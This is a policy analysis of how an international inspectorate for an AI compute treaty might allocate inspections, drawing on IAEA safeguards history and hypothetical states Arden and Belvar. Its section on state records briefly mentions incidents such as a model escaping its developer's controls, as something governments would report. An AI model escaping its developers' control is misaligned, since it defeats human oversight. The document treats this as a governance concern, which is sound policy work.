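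Computing capacity is a much worse guide to which countries could match an older model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also reports that the compute required for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same result. Arden has only 19 times as many chips as Belvar, so at that extreme a very efficient developer in Belvar could outdo an inefficient one with all of Arden's chips.

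Researchers track such gains as algorithmic efficiency, the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises its finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or close to a threefold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

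Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later put models and benchmarks on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they were never run on the same tests. Their estimates of efficiency gains are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts their figure at about sixfold a year, near the top of the earlier interval.

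MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after the main phase of training, and fits a line through the models that were the most efficient of their time. Those choices explain some of the gap between estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and progress, warns that all such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

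The rate matters a great deal to a treaty. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^24 operations to train today, which is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Their draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and such a group would need about two years for the job. After two years of progress, the requirement would be as follows:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations required | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
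|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours |

At MIRI's rates, a count of registered chips would soon be almost useless for identifying who could do this. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that governments would have to keep lowering thresholds, and that if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably stop working altogether.

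The table assumes that efficiency gains help small training runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, that would help at any scale. If 16 chips benefited only from that part, the run in the example would still take about twenty months. A 9% annual gain is far below other measures of efficiency progress, and hard to reconcile with the 8,000-fold fall for modest capabilities. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, also found that developers needed a lot of compute to discover and validate the largest algorithmic advances. If so, a country with few chips would have to wait for others to make them.

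A limit on compute could change this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the usual model, *C* = *A* × *T*, in which capability *C* is the quality of the algorithms *A* times training compute *T*. It then considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*. In that case, fixing compute would limit capability to *T*², and a treaty capping chips would be very effective. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. If a treaty held compute down for years, they might work just as hard on algorithms for small runs, and compute would gradually become a worse measure of capability.

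Better data can also reduce the number of chips needed. Epoch AI suggests that it may explain most of the progress credited to algorithms. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. This model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (its adjustable numbers) than Grok 4, yet achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers pruned, deduplicated and selected their data carefully. Parameter count is not the same as training compute, so the reduction in chips may be smaller or larger. Inspectors who only count chips would not detect gains from better data.

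Compute still limits what a model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the scores that developers can attain with a given amount of training compute. At 10^24 operations, the estimated scores were 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. An inspectorate could repeat this every year to check whether its thresholds were out of date, though it would need tests of dangerous skills.

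*United States vs China*, a market newsletter (Heffernan, 2026), reports an attempt by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to convert the compute gap between the two countries into time. The institute estimates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead by training on the output of American models. If inspection days were proportional to training compute, inspectors would spend 16 days in the United States for each day in China, although the two countries' models are only about six and a half months apart.

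### Which chips to count

A country's total computing capacity includes many chips used for work very different from frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which only 12 to 16 million were probably running. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply. Many of the remaining chips were used to serve cloud customers or to recommend posts and advertisements. Third-party estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its own chips for such recommendations.

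The difference between total compute and compute used for training may be greater in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or made at home, plus those they could use remotely abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's follow-up estimated the total from demand and reached nearly the same number, with only about 128,000 H100-equivalents used for training. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second method assumes that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. At 10% or 30%, the ends of its plausible range, the total would be about 5.6 million or 1.9 million.

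An inspectorate would want at least two figures for each country: the total number of chips and the largest number that someone could use together in one training run. The total matters because operators can reassign chips from advertising to training. How much the second figure adds depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit were 10^24 operations, 128,000 H100-equivalents in China could reach it in a little over two hours, so the rest of the country's chips would hardly matter. If the limit were a thousand times higher, the same group would need about three months, and inspectors would have good reason to ask whether another million chips could be added.

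Even the unit for measuring compute is open to argument. H100-equivalents usually compare chips by their peak speed at simple arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's work, describes an alternative index based on how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, world capacity grew 2.6-fold by peak speed and 4.6-fold by the new index. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the total by peak speed and 73% by the new index, so a country that had bought mainly Blackwells would get up to 46% more inspection if the treaty switched units. A limit on training could use peak speed, while a limit on the number of agents in operation would need something closer to the new index. However, the index is only a calculation, and one of the newest chips reached about half the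 predicted rate when Epoch AI tested it with a real model.

Figures on how operators use their chips are less reliable than chip counts. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters are already available. Software that reads such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Reliable counters on the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

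A chip count also misses undeclared chips, and there may be many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

### The United States, China and everyone else

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself. An inspectorate that divided 1,000 inspection days in proportion to compute would spend 720 in the United States, about 100 in China and about 180 elsewhere.

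China's allotment depends heavily on the measure. Epoch AI's count of large clusters for May 2025 found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance and China had 15%, which would give China 150 days. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's newer data, reports that China received 18% of AI chips by number, which would give it 180 days. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public. The American share still seems to be rising, as Banyan Hill puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

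Japan and Germany, the countries at the centre of the old complaint, would hardly appear in the inspection schedule because their role in large AI clusters is marginal, according to Epoch AI's 2025 count. The United States and China would replace them. Few governments in the early 1990s feared that Japan was about to break its promises, so the days spent there looked wasted. But Washington and Beijing each regard the other as the main danger, so Chinese officials would probably consider 720 days in the United States worthwhile.

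American officials might object to inspections based on computing capacity. Inspectors would spend about seven days in the United States for every day in China, which would make Cropsey's complaint easy to revive in Congress. The difference could be larger if inspectors divided their time according to the capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

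The American complaint would be strongest if the training limit were so low that either country could exceed it in an afternoon. A possible compromise would then be to allot inspection days by the square root of each country's computing capacity. If the two countries were the only members, the American share of 1,000 days would fall from 878 to 729, and China's would rise from 122 to 271. China would object, correctly, that it was getting more inspection per chip than the United States.

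### Whose data centre is it?

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which takes the case from the *Wall Street Journal*, notes that the arrangement is legal under American export rules. An inspectorate could count those chips toward the computing capacity of Malaysia, where they are, or of China, where the company using them is based. If the cloud partner is based in a third country, it could count them there instead.

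Counting compute by its user's country instead of its location also changes how it is divided among countries. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the compute by location. But in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which sorts the models in one of Epoch AI's databases by the developer's country, they have almost none of the compute for frontier training. An inspectorate that counted compute by user would have few reasons to visit any country except the United States and China.

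Suppose a company from Belvar runs a data centre in Arden with 50,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Belvar has at home. Arden's total of 950,000 includes them.

| Rule | Days at the Belvar company's site in Arden | Days at Arden's other sites | Days in Belvar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity alone, whichever state is charged | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Tenfold weight for Belvar, host charged | 34 | 621 | 345 |
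| Tenfold weight for Belvar, operator's state charged | 263 | 474 | 263 |

When inspection days follow capacity alone, the choice of which state a site counts toward affects only the states' official totals. The site gets 50 days either way, but Belvar's total rises from 50 to 100 if the treaty counts the site toward the operator's state. That would matter if each state had a cap or a guaranteed minimum.

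Once the record counts, where inspectors go depends heavily on whether the treaty attributes a site to its host or to the operator's state. If it attributes the site to the host, Belvar's company benefits from Arden's record, and inspectors spend 34 days at a site that would have got 263 if the company had built it at home. Belvar's firms would then have a strong reason to move abroad. If the treaty attributes the site to the operator's state, inspectors follow the company, but they spend 82 fewer days in Belvar, where they found the undeclared data centres.

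Keeping track of operators would also take a lot of work. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. Both companies are American, but a similar contract between companies in different countries could move that much compute from one state's total to another's in a day. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset on who uses compute that is separate from its data on who owns it, for much the same reason. Cloud companies could identify their large customers to an inspectorate, as banks do for regulators, but Ansari notes that a customer can divide its work among several providers.

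A workable division of inspections between the host state and the company's home state would follow what each can provide. Only the host can let inspectors into a data centre, so the treaty could count checks of chip numbers and cameras against the host. The company knows what it ran, so checks on its computing could count against its home state, and that state's record would affect only these checks. Both governments may have to cooperate to settle a dispute. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand, which China's embassy called unfounded. To settle that dispute, inspectors would need access to the data centres in Thailand and to Moonshot's records in China.

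Technical checks would also need some adjustment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system for two rival states, in which each re-runs declared work on hardware it trusts. If the data centre is in a third country, someone else controls the building, and the host government would also have to agree to the monitoring equipment.

### What could count as a record

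The IAEA's six state-specific factors list what a state's record might contain, but an AI inspectorate would need to be able to collect evidence on each one.

The state's legal obligations and the inspectorate's latest conclusion about its compliance would be the easiest to establish. Staff could look up whether a government had accepted visits to undeclared sites or compulsory monitoring data. The inspectorate could reach no conclusion about compliance until the first round of inspections.

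The AI counterpart to a country's nuclear industry and technical capabilities is its computing capacity and the skill to use it. Inspectors could look at chips, the fast connections between them, chip factories, and the results that local developers get from a given amount of compute. State-level judgment therefore needs nearly all the measurements that capacity-based allocation needs. It still faces the trouble with efficiency estimates, but it can account for an unusually efficient developer, which a chip count would miss.

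For AI, the state's own accounting system would be a national regulator with a register of chips. Inspectors could test the accuracy of the state's declarations by drawing serial numbers at random and checking whether each chip was at its registered location. The regulator's independence would be harder to measure. Inspectors could ask who appoints its head, whether its staff can enter a data centre without the company's consent, and whether it has ever ruled against a large domestic company. Few countries would do well on these questions at present. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal right to require testing.

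Which measures the inspectorate can use depends partly on the data centre buildings. Monitoring equipment could be installed in some within weeks, while others might need new wiring or stricter security clearances. The share of a country's chips under working remote monitoring would be a fair indicator if inspectors distinguished technical obstacles from refusals.

Inspectors can measure cooperation partly by timing it. They would record the hours between arriving at the gate and entering the server hall, and the days between sending a question and getting a complete reply. Whether a reply is complete can be disputed, because a government can answer promptly and leave out the important part, so the treaty would need a standard form for routine questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define outright refusal as a breach of procedure, and that inspectors could presume the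 refusal concealed a real violation, as in nuclear safeguards.

A country's record would include unresolved discrepancies and how it reports incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's controls. Inspectors could compare the government's reports with incidents they learn about independently, because a count of reports alone would make a government that concealed every incident look as if it had none. If inspectors hear of twenty serious incidents from journalists and whistleblowers, and the government had already reported fifteen of them, it is probably reporting about three-quarters of its serious incidents. The comparison works only if the independent sources are about as likely to hear of unreported incidents as reported ones, which is doubtful where officials punish people for talking.

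### Which IAEA tools transfer

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. For each, she asked how complex an AI version would be, whether it needed several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating |
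|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | News, research papers, patents, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low |

Krawec gives her lowest rating to the hardware list, which capacity-based allocation needs. She considers the idea sound but marks it down because no international body has the power to demand such lists. A treaty would create that body, so its negotiators should not read the rating as a technical objection. Her list would include networking equipment, which would help inspectors work out how many chips could train a model together.

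She would keep the lists confidential, as the IAEA keeps states' declarations. That would make companies more willing to provide them, but the capacity rule would lose part of its appeal, because a government could no longer recompute its rivals' shares of inspection from public figures unless the inspectorate published at least the national totals.

The open-source database could start without a treaty or any government's consent. The IAEA's version collects material by keyword and refreshes twice a day. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, confirm or discard the entries and correct the labels, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI inspectorate could easily spare that much staff time. The database's main weakness as evidence of a state's record is that open countries publish more about their own failures. Belvar might have a nearly empty file because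 its newspapers don't write about data centres.

Voluntary reports would help mostly by making reporting more frequent. A state that must report to the IAEA once a year can choose to do so every month, so inspectors notice discrepancies sooner. Krawec sees system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, as a start for voluntary reporting on AI. But system cards are evidence about companies, and a developer may publish excellent ones in a country whose government reports nothing.

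Krawec's ratings are her own judgments, and no AI treaty exists in which to test them. More broadly, she recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and independent checks, as the IAEA does. This approach would suit either rule for allocating inspections, because a false chip count and a false claim of good conduct are both harder to maintain when three separate sources have to agree.

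### Starting without a record

On the day an AI treaty entered into force, no state would have complied with it or broken it. A careless formula could do real damage at this point. One common way to estimate the chance that the next inspection will find a breach is

(*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

where *b* is the number of breaches in *n* inspections so far. With no inspections, every state starts at one half.

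Suppose Belvar complies fully. In the first year, inspection days follow capacity, each inspection takes ten days, and inspectors find nothing wrong in 95 visits to Arden and five to Belvar. Arden's estimate falls to 1/97 and Belvar's to 1/7. If the inspectorate then weights each country's capacity by its estimate, Belvar's inspection time rises from 50 days to 422 in the second year, only because it received few visits in the first. If the second year is clean too, Belvar's inspection time falls to 143 days in the third, but its government may have left the treaty by then.

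The remedy is to leave each state's weight at one until inspectors have visited it a minimum number of times, perhaps twenty. Small states would reach that number sooner if the treaty gave each a few extra visits in the early years. The treaty could describe these visits as checks on initial declarations.

Compliance with other treaties, such as nuclear or chemical ones, would be a poor substitute for an AI record when assessing the United States and China, which have no record under comprehensive nuclear safeguards. How a government handles plutonium may also be a poor guide to how it would supervise its technology companies.

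Waiting for a proper record is also risky because AI keeps getting more efficient. If the first conclusion about a country took four years, the IAEA's usual minimum, the compute required for a given capability would fall 81-fold in that time, even if efficiency only tripled each year. By the time Arden earned its reduction, a much smaller group of its chips could do the same harm, and an assessment of its clusters from the first year would be badly out of date.

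### When a company breaks the rules

Much of the evidence in a state's record would concern private companies. By April 2026, the US Justice Department had indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and arrested one of its executives. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors accused the employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to another company that was sending the servers to China despite American export controls. Epoch AI puts the quantity at roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times Belvar's entire stock. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claimed that $510 million worth of the servers reached China. These were still allegations in April.

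The controls are American law, so the case would not be a breach of an international agreement. But if an AI treaty required states to report all large transfers of chips, the case would count against the United States, because chips left an American company without a correct record of their destination. It could also count in the country's favour, because its authorities publicly investigated and prosecuted people at a major domestic company. If an inspectorate considered only the breach, governments could best protect their records by never investigating.

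A company's conduct should count against its state only if the government took part, knew and did nothing, or obstructed the inspectors. Prompt detection and reporting should count in the state's favor. The Supermicro case shows how hard it can be to judge whether a state reported promptly. According to Epoch AI, the US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment made the matter public. Inspectors would have wanted to hear about the hold when it was imposed, but prosecutors building a case had reason to keep quiet. A confidential channel to the inspectorate would largely meet both needs.

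China's position would depend on its own declaration. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so its authorities had no domestic offence to pursue. But if the servers had arrived and China had left them off the register it gave the inspectorate, the omission would count against China, whatever the American sellers had done.

A government could try to exploit this distinction by letting a nominally private company do what the treaty forbids. The government would still be responsible for compliance, as states are under nuclear safeguards. The inspectorate could send its extra inspectors to the company, wherever it operates, and keep the state's weight unchanged until it had evidence about the government. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Records on these five companies would cover most of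 the chips, though inspectors would need separate records on the developers that rent them.

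## Whether states can be judged without political bias

Inspectors can agree on the facts of a state's record and still disagree about how much extra inspection it justifies. Whoever decides this has power over governments, and governments will want to know whether the assessors favor some states over others. The IAEA's members argued about this from 2012 to 2014, after the agency announced plans to extend its state-level concept from about fifty trusted countries to all the others.

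### Russia's challenge

Russia had supported the safeguards reforms of the 1990s. But at a meeting of the IAEA's board in June 2012, its delegation attacked the plan so strongly that some people in the room said they were in shock, according to *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012). Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, could not establish exactly what Russia objected to, even after about three dozen conversations on the subject. Most of the people he asked thought its reasons were political. They mentioned American dominance in intelligence, the fear that an IAEA finding on Iran might be used to justify a war, and older quarrels over Libya, Syria and missile defence.

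Russia had little to lose as a nuclear-weapon state, but other critics had more at stake. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) named Argentina and Brazil alongside Russia as states in conflict with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and neither Argentina nor Brazil had an Additional Protocol. Russia's differences with the West over safeguards also predate the war in Ukraine, as Grajewski (2024) points out in *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order*.

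At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2012, Russia and several other states argued that the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, would end up making subjective and political judgments about countries. They wanted a definition of "safeguards-relevant information", the material staff would base those judgments on. They also asked why the secretariat could introduce the concept without approval from the board or the Conference. The secretariat replied that it already had the authority.

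Russia also complained of double standards. South Korea had secretly enriched uranium with a laser but, unlike Iran, was not found in non-compliance. Hibbs notes that some Western experts agreed in principle, though many of them added that South Korea's experiments were trivial compared with Iran's long deception. The example is awkward for Russia's argument because governments sit on the board that makes these findings. If politics explains the difference, the governments were at least as much to blame as the inspectors.

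The Conference asked the Director General for a report, and the IAEA issued *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* in August 2013. The report was 11 pages long, and the IAEA asked the board only to "take note" of it, a formula that means neither approval nor disapproval.

The board did so, but the argument resumed a week later in a committee of the General Conference, as the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2014) shows. Saudi Arabia's delegate asked how the IAEA could have been applying the concept in about 50 countries for a decade. Syria's delegate asked for a document showing when the IAEA had begun to apply it. Russia's delegate complained that the secretariat kept interpreting texts in its own favour. He cited a chairman's summary of a 1995 board discussion, which the secretariat treated as a decision that inspectors should check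 whether states' declarations were complete. A legal officer replied that the board had made decisions through such summaries for many years, and that the duty to check came from the safeguards agreements in any case. Spain and Italy supported her.

After six technical meetings with member states, the Director General issued a second report in August 2014, this time of more than 60 pages. In it the IAEA gave several assurances:

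- the concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or for the agency;
- staff would follow uniform processes and treat all states with the same type of safeguards agreement alike;
- staff would consult a government before changing how inspectors work in its country;
- if another state supplied an allegation, staff would check it and take it up first with the state concerned.

The board took note of this report too, which a delegation at the United Nations welcomed. The General Conference then adopted a resolution by consensus, adding that a state must agree to the practical arrangements for any new measures in the field.

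The promise of equal treatment covers only states with the same type of agreement, so nuclear-weapon states kept their lighter terms. If an AI treaty gave the United States and China their own type of agreement, the same promise would not entitle other members to the same treatment as those two countries.

### What the critics wanted, and Rockwood's reply

Russia made its fullest case in October 2014, in Berdennikov (2014), *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. Ambassador Grigory Berdennikov praised the old checklists because under them the amount of material and the type of plant determined the inspections, whatever a country's political system. He called the August report a significant step but thought its protections were incomplete.

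Berdennikov objected to two of the six state-specific factors, a state's cooperation and the IAEA's experience there, because both depend on the secretariat's opinion. He thought a third, technical capabilities, was vague enough to cover almost anything. The IAEA gives only examples of what each factor covers, and he feared that staff could add more without asking the board.

He worried most about information from outsiders, because intelligence services might send the IAEA false allegations or use its inspectors to check their own reports. He wanted the agency to disclose the source of any information it had not collected through its own inspections, and to defend that information in open debate at the board. If a state had no Additional Protocol and agency staff were dissatisfied with its explanation, they would have to report to the board and let it decide what to do.

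This last proposal would protect states from biased staff by giving the decision to governments, which have political interests of their own. Given the board's long delay over Iran, a state with allies on the board might gain a lot of time.

In her article for the Arms Control Association, Rockwood, the former IAEA lawyer, warns that critics were using the dispute to attack the agency's right to look for undeclared material at all. She saw this as a greater danger than the loss of the concept. Some critics argued that inspectors could follow up signs of secret work but not search for them. She thinks this disingenuous, since inspectors who don't look are unlikely to find anything. If the critics won, a country without an Additional Protocol, such as Iran, could block an investigation, and safeguards might return to the methods that had failed in Iraq.

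Her legal argument about the right to search is convincing. But a right to look everywhere doesn't settle where to look most, and staff with an unquestioned right could still use it mainly against governments they disliked. Her reply therefore doesn't answer Berdennikov's complaint about the two factors, even if his remedy is poor.

The best evidence that IAEA staff can resist pressure comes from Iraq in 2003. The American government backed claims that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors looked for evidence of this, found none and said so, and they were right. According to Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, Russia had given them information in 2002 that supported their doubts. Russia had also told the agency about weapons work in South Africa in the early 1990s. One government's intelligence can therefore be used to clear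 a country as well as to accuse it, and Russia had itself supplied the kind of information it later distrusted.

### What member states could check

GAO reviewed the concept in May 2013, after interviewing officials from 16 countries. It found that the IAEA had not clearly defined or communicated how it would implement the concept. Officials at one foreign mission in Vienna said the concept could not be "a blank check for the agency to do whatever it wants". IAEA officials told GAO that they did not intend to give countries specific details of implementation, and that some countries might never support the concept however they explained it. They may well have been right about those countries, but that was a poor reason to withhold details from the others. The 2014 report answered part of the criticism by describing the six factors and the planning process at length.

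Supporters of the concept had interests too. Japan, Germany and Canada all backed it, and GAO reports that inspection in Canada fell by two-thirds, from a peak of 1,337 person-days in 2004 to 436 in 2011. Starting from a peak exaggerates the fall, but Canada still gained enough from the assessors' good opinion that its government is hardly neutral on whether they are fair.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, later argued that member states had become less able to check the inspectors' work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, published his paper, *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017). It compared the IAEA's annual implementation reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015. The 2000 report gave the share of facilities where inspectors had met their goals, and analysed the reasons for failures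 without naming the country. The 2010 report gave only the number of facilities where inspectors had met their goals. The 2015 report included neither figure, although it still counted inspections and person-days.

Adding up the figures he reprints gives the following totals for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements:

| Group of states | Person-days, 2010 | Objectives met, 2010 | Person-days, 2015 | Objectives met, 2015 |
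|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated safeguards | 4,121 | 92% | 4,260 | Not reported |
| Broader conclusion, integrated safeguards not fully in place | 663 | 89% | 358 | Not reported |
| Additional Protocol, no broader conclusion | 999 | 86% | 43 | Not reported |
| No Additional Protocol | 972 | 87% | 2,550 | Not reported |

In 2010, a government that suspected bias could see from the report that inspectors met their objectives about as often in trusted countries as in others. A large gap could have meant that staff were being lenient with some states or facing obstruction in others. By 2015, the report no longer allowed that comparison.

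Meanwhile, the share of person-days spent in countries without an Additional Protocol had risen from 14% to 35%. Enrichment plants account for four-fifths of the increase, and most of it was probably in Iran, which had accepted daily visits under an interim deal with six powers. States also moved between groups as they adopted the protocol or received the broader conclusion. So what looks like a breach of the IAEA's promise not to shift effort between groups of states may not be one. Readers cannot tell from totals alone whether a change came from a biased assessment or a negotiated deal, which supports Heinonen's case for publishing more.

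### Iran and trust since 2014

The dispute over the concept became quieter, but delegates still used the term when a General Conference committee discussed safeguards in September 2023 (the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Meeting* (2023)). Arguments about Iran have been sharper.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. That September, Ulyanov (2025), Russia's permanent representative to the international organizations, blamed the strikes for the grave state of safeguards in Iran. In November, the Russian Federation (2025) told the IAEA board that nothing in the Director General's latest report called for a resolution. In a joint statement, China, Iran and Russia called another part of his reporting "politically driven". They argued that the Security Council resolution it was based on had expired on 18 October 2025, and that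 European governments' attempt to restore the older sanctions had no legal force.

The joint complaint was about the Director General's mandate, so neither correct measurements nor better procedures for weighing evidence could have prevented it. The November statement was about what governments should do with a report. Neither is good evidence that IAEA staff assessed Iran unfairly, but both show how little technical assurances matter when sanctions and war are at stake. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of these disputes by separating decisions about where to carry out routine inspections from decisions about penalties.

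The strikes also make any record of cooperation harder to judge. If a rival bombs Belvar's data centre and inspectors cannot enter the ruins, the lost access should not count against Belvar the way refusing them entry would. But Belvar could then cite safety to refuse entry for years, and someone would have to decide when safety no longer justified keeping inspectors out.

### Staff, money and tips

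Russian diplomats knew that senior staff who had worked for American government laboratories and agencies had guided much of the development of safeguards. Hibbs reports that this fitted a Russian view that the West had sidelined Russia after the Cold War. An AI inspectorate would have a worse version of this problem, because many of the people best able to interpret a frontier training run will have worked for the few, mostly American or Chinese, companies whose data centres they would inspect. Mixed teams and a ban on inspectors assessing their own country or former employer would help, but both rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

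Funding also raises suspicions of bias. According to GAO, in 2011 the United States paid $111.1 million (26%) of the IAEA's $433.1 million regular budget and $24.8 million (63%) of the $39.3 million in voluntary contributions to safeguards. If members of an AI treaty paid in proportion to their compute, the American share would be about 72%, and the United States could nearly close the inspectorate by withholding its dues. Capping each member's share at 25% would prevent that, but if the United States and China both paid the maximum, the other members would have to pay half the budget while hosting less than a fifth of the compute.

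Tips from rival states are harder to do without, because American and Chinese intelligence services will probably know more about hidden data centres in each other's countries than any inspectorate could learn alone. The IAEA says that information from third parties is a very small part of what it uses, and that it has found only some of it credible.

How much a tip is worth depends on how readily its supplier would send a false one. Let *p* be the chance, before any tip, that a building hides a data centre. Let *h* be the chance that the supplier reports it if it does, and *f* the chance that the supplier reports it if it does not. After a tip, the chance that the building hides a data centre is

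*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a building has a 2% chance of violating the treaty (*p*), and a government would report it 60% of the time if it were in violation (*h*) and 3% of the time if it were not (*f*), then a tip raises the chance of a violation to 29%, which easily justifies a visit. If a hostile government would accuse a compliant building 30% of the time, with or without good evidence, the chance after a tip is only 4%. Staff could estimate *f* for each government from its earlier tips, which would give governments a reason to be careful about what they send.

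Full disclosure of sources, as Berdennikov wanted, would end most intelligence sharing, because no intelligence service will expose an agent for the sake of an inspection. A narrower, more practical rule would let a tip justify a question or a visit, but not change a state's weight until inspectors had confirmed the tip themselves. The accused government would learn the allegation but not its source. The inspectorate would also need to limit visits prompted by tips, since 30 false tips a year, at five days each, would subject Belvar to 150 days of inspection, three times its proportional share.

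### Rules to restrain the assessors

Publishing the criteria would answer the clearest complaint GAO heard. An inspectorate could go further and publish fixed weights. Suppose every state starts at a weight of one, and each undeclared data centre that inspectors find adds two. Inspectors have found two in Belvar, so its weight is five and it gets 208 of the 1,000 inspection days. No assessor would choose that number, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

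Equal weights would still affect states unequally. If Belvar alone had been caught with one undeclared data centre, its inspection time would rise from 50 days to 136. If Arden alone had been caught with one, its time would rise from 950 days to 983, which its operators might not notice. Fixed weights also treat a careless omission like a planned deception unless the treaty defines the difference, and then someone has to decide which kind Belvar's was. Governments would argue over those definitions as they did over South Korea and Iran. They would also know in advance how much extra inspection a violation could bring. Belvar could work out that a third hidden data centre would add 61 days, and only if inspectors found it.

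Where judgment is unavoidable, several assessors can propose weights independently, and using the median limits the effect of bias. If five assessors propose weights for Belvar of 4, 5, 5, 20 and 20, the average is 10.8, which would give it 362 days. The median is 5, which would give it 208. Two hostile assessors can push the average as high as they like, but they cannot move the median outside the range that the other three propose. This protection fails if a bloc of governments controls three of the five seats, so how members appoint assessors matters more than the choice between median and average.

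The inspectorate could also have reviewers grade incidents without knowing where they happened. A reviewer can judge a nine-hour wait at a gate, or a declaration that omits 3,000 chips, without the country's name. This would not work for a country's whole file, because reviewers could easily tell the American file from Belvar's. But the inspectorate could still check whether the same reviewers graded incidents more harshly once they saw the name.

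The IAEA's own protections against bias are mostly internal. Besides the committee review of each state's report, staff use structured methods meant to reduce individual bias, and a separate quality section checks the results. These measures can catch one analyst's prejudice but are less likely to catch one that most of the department shares, and outside governments have to trust that they work.

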